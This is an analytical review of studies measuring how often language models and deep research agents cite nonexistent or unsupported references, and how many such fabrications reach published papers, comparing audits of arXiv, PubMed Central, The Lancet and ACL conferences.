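A model with search can look for papers instead of recalling them, but it may still cite something that doesn't exist. In April 2026, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited in answers to 100 research questions. It counted an address as hallucinated if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Rates ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

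Deep research agents carry out many searches and write long reports. The two in the study had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. But Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses, so the combined rate mostly reflects its results. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight models with ordinary search. The study therefore doesn't show that agents are generally worse.

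The archive had never recorded any of the broken addresses given by four OpenAI models with ordinary search. If the models had copied these addresses from search results, we would expect at least a few to be for pages that had since disappeared. The models may have written some of the addresses from memory, even though they could search.

We can't compare these rates with the share of fabricated references in tests without search. A real paper with a mistyped address counts as an error here, while an invented paper whose address leads to a working but unrelated page does not.

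When models used a tool to test each link before answering, the share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5-nano often repeated bad addresses after the tool had flagged them, in some cases for up to 14 rounds. The tool couldn't classify about a fifth of the links from GPT-5.1 and Claude, often because a site blocked automated visits.

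A real source may not support the claim it's cited for. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about law, medicine, research and coding. For all subjects except coding, they counted a claim as hallucinated if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. Search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from about 60% to about 30%, but much of the remaining error came from real sources that didn't support what the model wrote.

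Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in choosing citations. Their system, which takes every candidate from Semantic Scholar, decides where a paragraph needs citations and which papers to cite. It scored an F1 of 89.7% for finding the places but only 39.2% under the strictest scoring of the whole task. GPT-5.1, in a similar pipeline, scored 10.3%. Some of the papers marked wrong may have been reasonable alternatives to the ones originally cited.

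Scores with search don't measure parametric knowledge, because a correct reference may come from the model's memory, from the search engine or from a page the model opened. Memory still seems to matter, since Rao and Callison-Burch found that all three of their search-enabled models did much worse on papers published after their knowledge cutoffs. But we can't tell from the score alone how much each source contributed.

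Search creates an even more basic problem for the abstract-based test, because the prompt contains the focal paper's title and authors. A model could find the paper online, copy its reference list and reach 100% recall without any knowledge of the field. Blocking the paper itself wouldn't be enough, since databases and other websites often reproduce the list.

Running the same model with and without search can show how much search helps, if nothing else changes. OpenJudge's program supports both modes, but its default prompt for search also includes an instruction to verify papers before recommending them. A tester who keeps the defaults would measure the combined effect of search and this instruction. To isolate search, the tester would need to write one prompt for both modes and block every page that shows the focal paper's references.

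## Whether the same errors appear in published papers

Laboratory tests count the references that models invent, but they don't show how many of those references reach published papers. To estimate that number, Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities) and a random 10% of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

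### Separating fabrications from ordinary errors

Real references sometimes fail to match, so Zhao and colleagues didn't count every unmatched reference as fabricated. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so they used a regression to estimate how far it later rose above that level, and attributed the excess to language models. For example, if 0.8% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.1% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.3% were fabricated, without knowing which ones.

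The table shows their estimates for August 2025.

| Source | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the monthly total because it is so large. Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued until December.

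This method works only if ordinary errors stay equally common. They might be more common in papers from 2025, because databases may still lack the newest works those papers cite. The final search in Google Scholar should find many of these works. The unmatched share also began to rise in 2023, and databases have had plenty of time to add the works cited that year. The estimate could also be too low, because the program checks only titles and so misses references that pair a real title with invented authors.

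### How the patterns compare with the test

Published fabrications do not seem to follow gaps in models' knowledge, which would make them rarer in the fields that models know best. Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates of fabrication in the social sciences and computer science. Yet GPT-4o's references existed more often in the humanities and social sciences than in the natural sciences, and the ten-model audit found the smallest share of unmatched references in artificial intelligence.

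The likely reason is that researchers in these fields use language models more. Zhao and colleagues estimated this use from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found a correlation of 0.44 with fabrication across subfields, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. The high rate in the social sciences may also partly reflect its source, SSRN preprints, whereas the rates for medicine and biology come mostly from journal articles.

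The results on prominent authors are closer to what we would expect from the test, in which GPT-4o tended to recommend highly cited papers. Names on fabricated references were less likely than names on real ones to belong to an identifiable researcher. Those that did belonged to researchers with, on average, 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the researchers credited in comparable real references. Fabricated references also tended to list fewer authors, as GPT-4o's recommendations did.

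However, authors may be less likely to question a reference with a familiar name on it. If so, fabricated references that credit prominent researchers would get past checking more often, and they would make up a larger share of the fabrications in published papers than of those the model produces.

The real references in papers that also contain fabricated ones are a better comparison with the test, because many of them may also have come from a model. These real references also favoured more productive and more cited researchers than the reference lists of similar papers did. But the papers with fabricated references tended to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those of comparable papers. Newcomers might cite famous researchers more often even without a model, so it would help to compare the same authors' reference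 lists before and after they started using one.

### The Lancet audit and its unit

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a letter in *The Lancet* about fabricated references in PubMed Central's open-access papers. They found 4,046 of them in 2,810 papers published between January 2023 and February 18, 2026, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

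According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a program looked up the record that each reference's identifier pointed to and compared it with the reference. If the two disagreed, the program filtered out likely false alarms and searched for the work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had it. Its precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references it counted as fabricated may be false alarms.

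The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. This rate is easy to confuse with two other measures, so the table shows all three for early 2026. The last row uses the audit's average of about 39 checked references per paper.

| Measure | Rate in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | 56.9 |
| Papers with at least one, per 10,000 papers | 36 (1 in 277) |
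| Fabricated references per 10,000 references checked | About 1.4 |

Coverage of the audit mixes these measures. CIDRAP reports a "fabrication rate" of 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles and 10.6 for other papers. Across the whole audit, there were 16.4 fabricated references and 11.4 affected papers per 10,000. CIDRAP's figures must count affected papers, because they could only average to 16.4 if nearly all the papers were reviews, and most aren't.

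The audit didn't establish where the fabricated references came from. Besides language models, the letter mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts) as possible sources. For example, the same two people co-authored 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total.

### Why the two totals can't be added

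The 4,046 fabricated references in the Lancet audit and the 146,932 estimated by Zhao and colleagues overlap, because both studies cover PubMed Central papers from 2025. The Lancet figure is a count of individual references that a program flagged over about three years, while the Zhao figure is a statistical estimate for a single year, partly based on projection.

The studies also disagree about PubMed Central. The papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled there had about 51 references each, so a fabricated share of 0.27% works out to about 1,390 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The Lancet audit found 51.3 per 10,000 at the end of 2025, less than 4% of that.

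Much of the gap probably comes from which references the Lancet audit checked. HealthDay (2026) reports that the audit excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed number. An invented paper has no PubMed record, so a reference to one will often lack a number, although a model may make one up or someone may attach the wrong one. The audit may therefore have excluded most of the fabricated references. Practical Neurology notes that the researchers estimated the program's precision but not its recall, so we don't know how many fabricated references the program missed.

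Zhao and colleagues' estimate could also be too high if ordinary errors became more common. Researchers could find out how much each problem contributes by running both methods on the same papers and searching by hand for a sample of the references that only one method flags.

### Papers from language technology conferences

*HalluCitation Matters*, which first appeared in January 2026, relied on checking by hand. It covered 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language technology. A program selected references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, then flagged those whose titles had no close match in a database. This left 4,104 suspicious references in 2,950 papers.

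The researchers confirmed a nonexistent reference in only 295 of these papers, 20 from 2024 (0.28% of all papers that year) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). The share was 3.70% at EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences. They stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one nonexistent reference, so they counted affected papers, not fabricated references. The true number is probably higher, because the program ignored references to most other journals and conferences.

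These results also allow a rough check on subtracting a baseline. The share of papers with a suspicious reference rose 3.8 percentage points, from 14.3% in 2024 to 18.1% in 2025, but the confirmed share rose only 2.3 points. Subtracting the 2024 level would therefore have given the right direction but overstated the increase by about 60%. Zhao and colleagues cleaned their data more thoroughly and measured references instead of papers, so their error could be much smaller.

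In 2026, the ACL organisers found references to nonexistent work in more than 100 papers they had already accepted, and rejected those papers after experts confirmed the errors (ACL, 2026).

Not all such errors come from language models. *GhostCite* found the same wrong title for a paper on image recognition in 16 conference papers. The "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions, gave that title and was the likely source. Authors can also copy an invented reference from someone else's paper, so a fabricated reference in a paper doesn't show that the paper's authors used a model.

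### Why published rates are so much lower

*GhostCite* used the same program to check references from models and from published papers, so the two can be compared directly. When the researchers asked 13 models for references on 40 areas of computer science, 50.3% were invalid, meaning the program found no work with a closely matching title. The program flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references in papers from eight conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security. After checking these by hand, the researchers judged 739 to be invalid, or about 1 in 3,000 of all the references in those papers.

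The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because people reviewed only the flagged references from the published papers, and more than half of those were real. The papers also date from 2020 to 2025, so some came out before ChatGPT. But these problems are far too small to explain a roughly 1,500-fold gap.

One reason for the gap is that most published references probably don't come from models. *GhostCite* surveyed researchers and found that 87.2% used AI tools, mostly to polish their writing, while 72.6% relied on Google Scholar's "cite" button to prepare references. The button can reproduce database errors, but it usually starts from a real record.

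Many AI tools also search for papers instead of recalling them, and authors remove some of the invented references they receive. Only 13 of 75 AI users in the survey admitted citing suggested papers without reading them, though people probably overstate how careful they are. Zhao and colleagues found lower fabrication rates in papers by larger teams, perhaps partly because more people can spot a mistake.

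Even experts who check their references can miss a fabricated one. Topaz told 林 (2026), in an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, about using a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checking every reference, knowing that models invent them. A journal editor still found a fabricated reference.

The following calculation shows how these steps could turn a high test rate into a low published rate. The numbers are illustrative. Only the last has much evidence behind it, since Zhao and colleagues found that 85.3% of the fabricated references in a set of bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal versions.

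| Step | Assumed share |
|---|---|
| References that a model suggests | 20% |
| Suggestions that the model writes from memory, without search | 25% |
| References from memory that are fabricated | 40% |
| Fabricated references that the authors miss | 15% |
| Remaining fabrications that reviewers and editors miss | 85% |

For simplicity, suppose that models never fabricate references when they search. The published rate is then:

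0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.00255

That is about 0.26%, or 1 fabricated reference in every 390, even though the model invents 40% of the references it writes from memory. (The calculation ignores the slight shortening of the list when authors remove references.)

Many other combinations would give the same result, so we can't infer a model's fabrication rate from a published rate. If the model's rate fell from 40% to 20% but authors took twice as many references from models, the published rate would stay at 0.26%. This may be why Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references kept increasing while models improved.

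Researchers could replace these assumptions with measurements by asking authors to record where each reference in a draft came from and which ones they later removed. The records would also show whether authors discard suggestions mainly because the works don't exist or because they aren't relevant.
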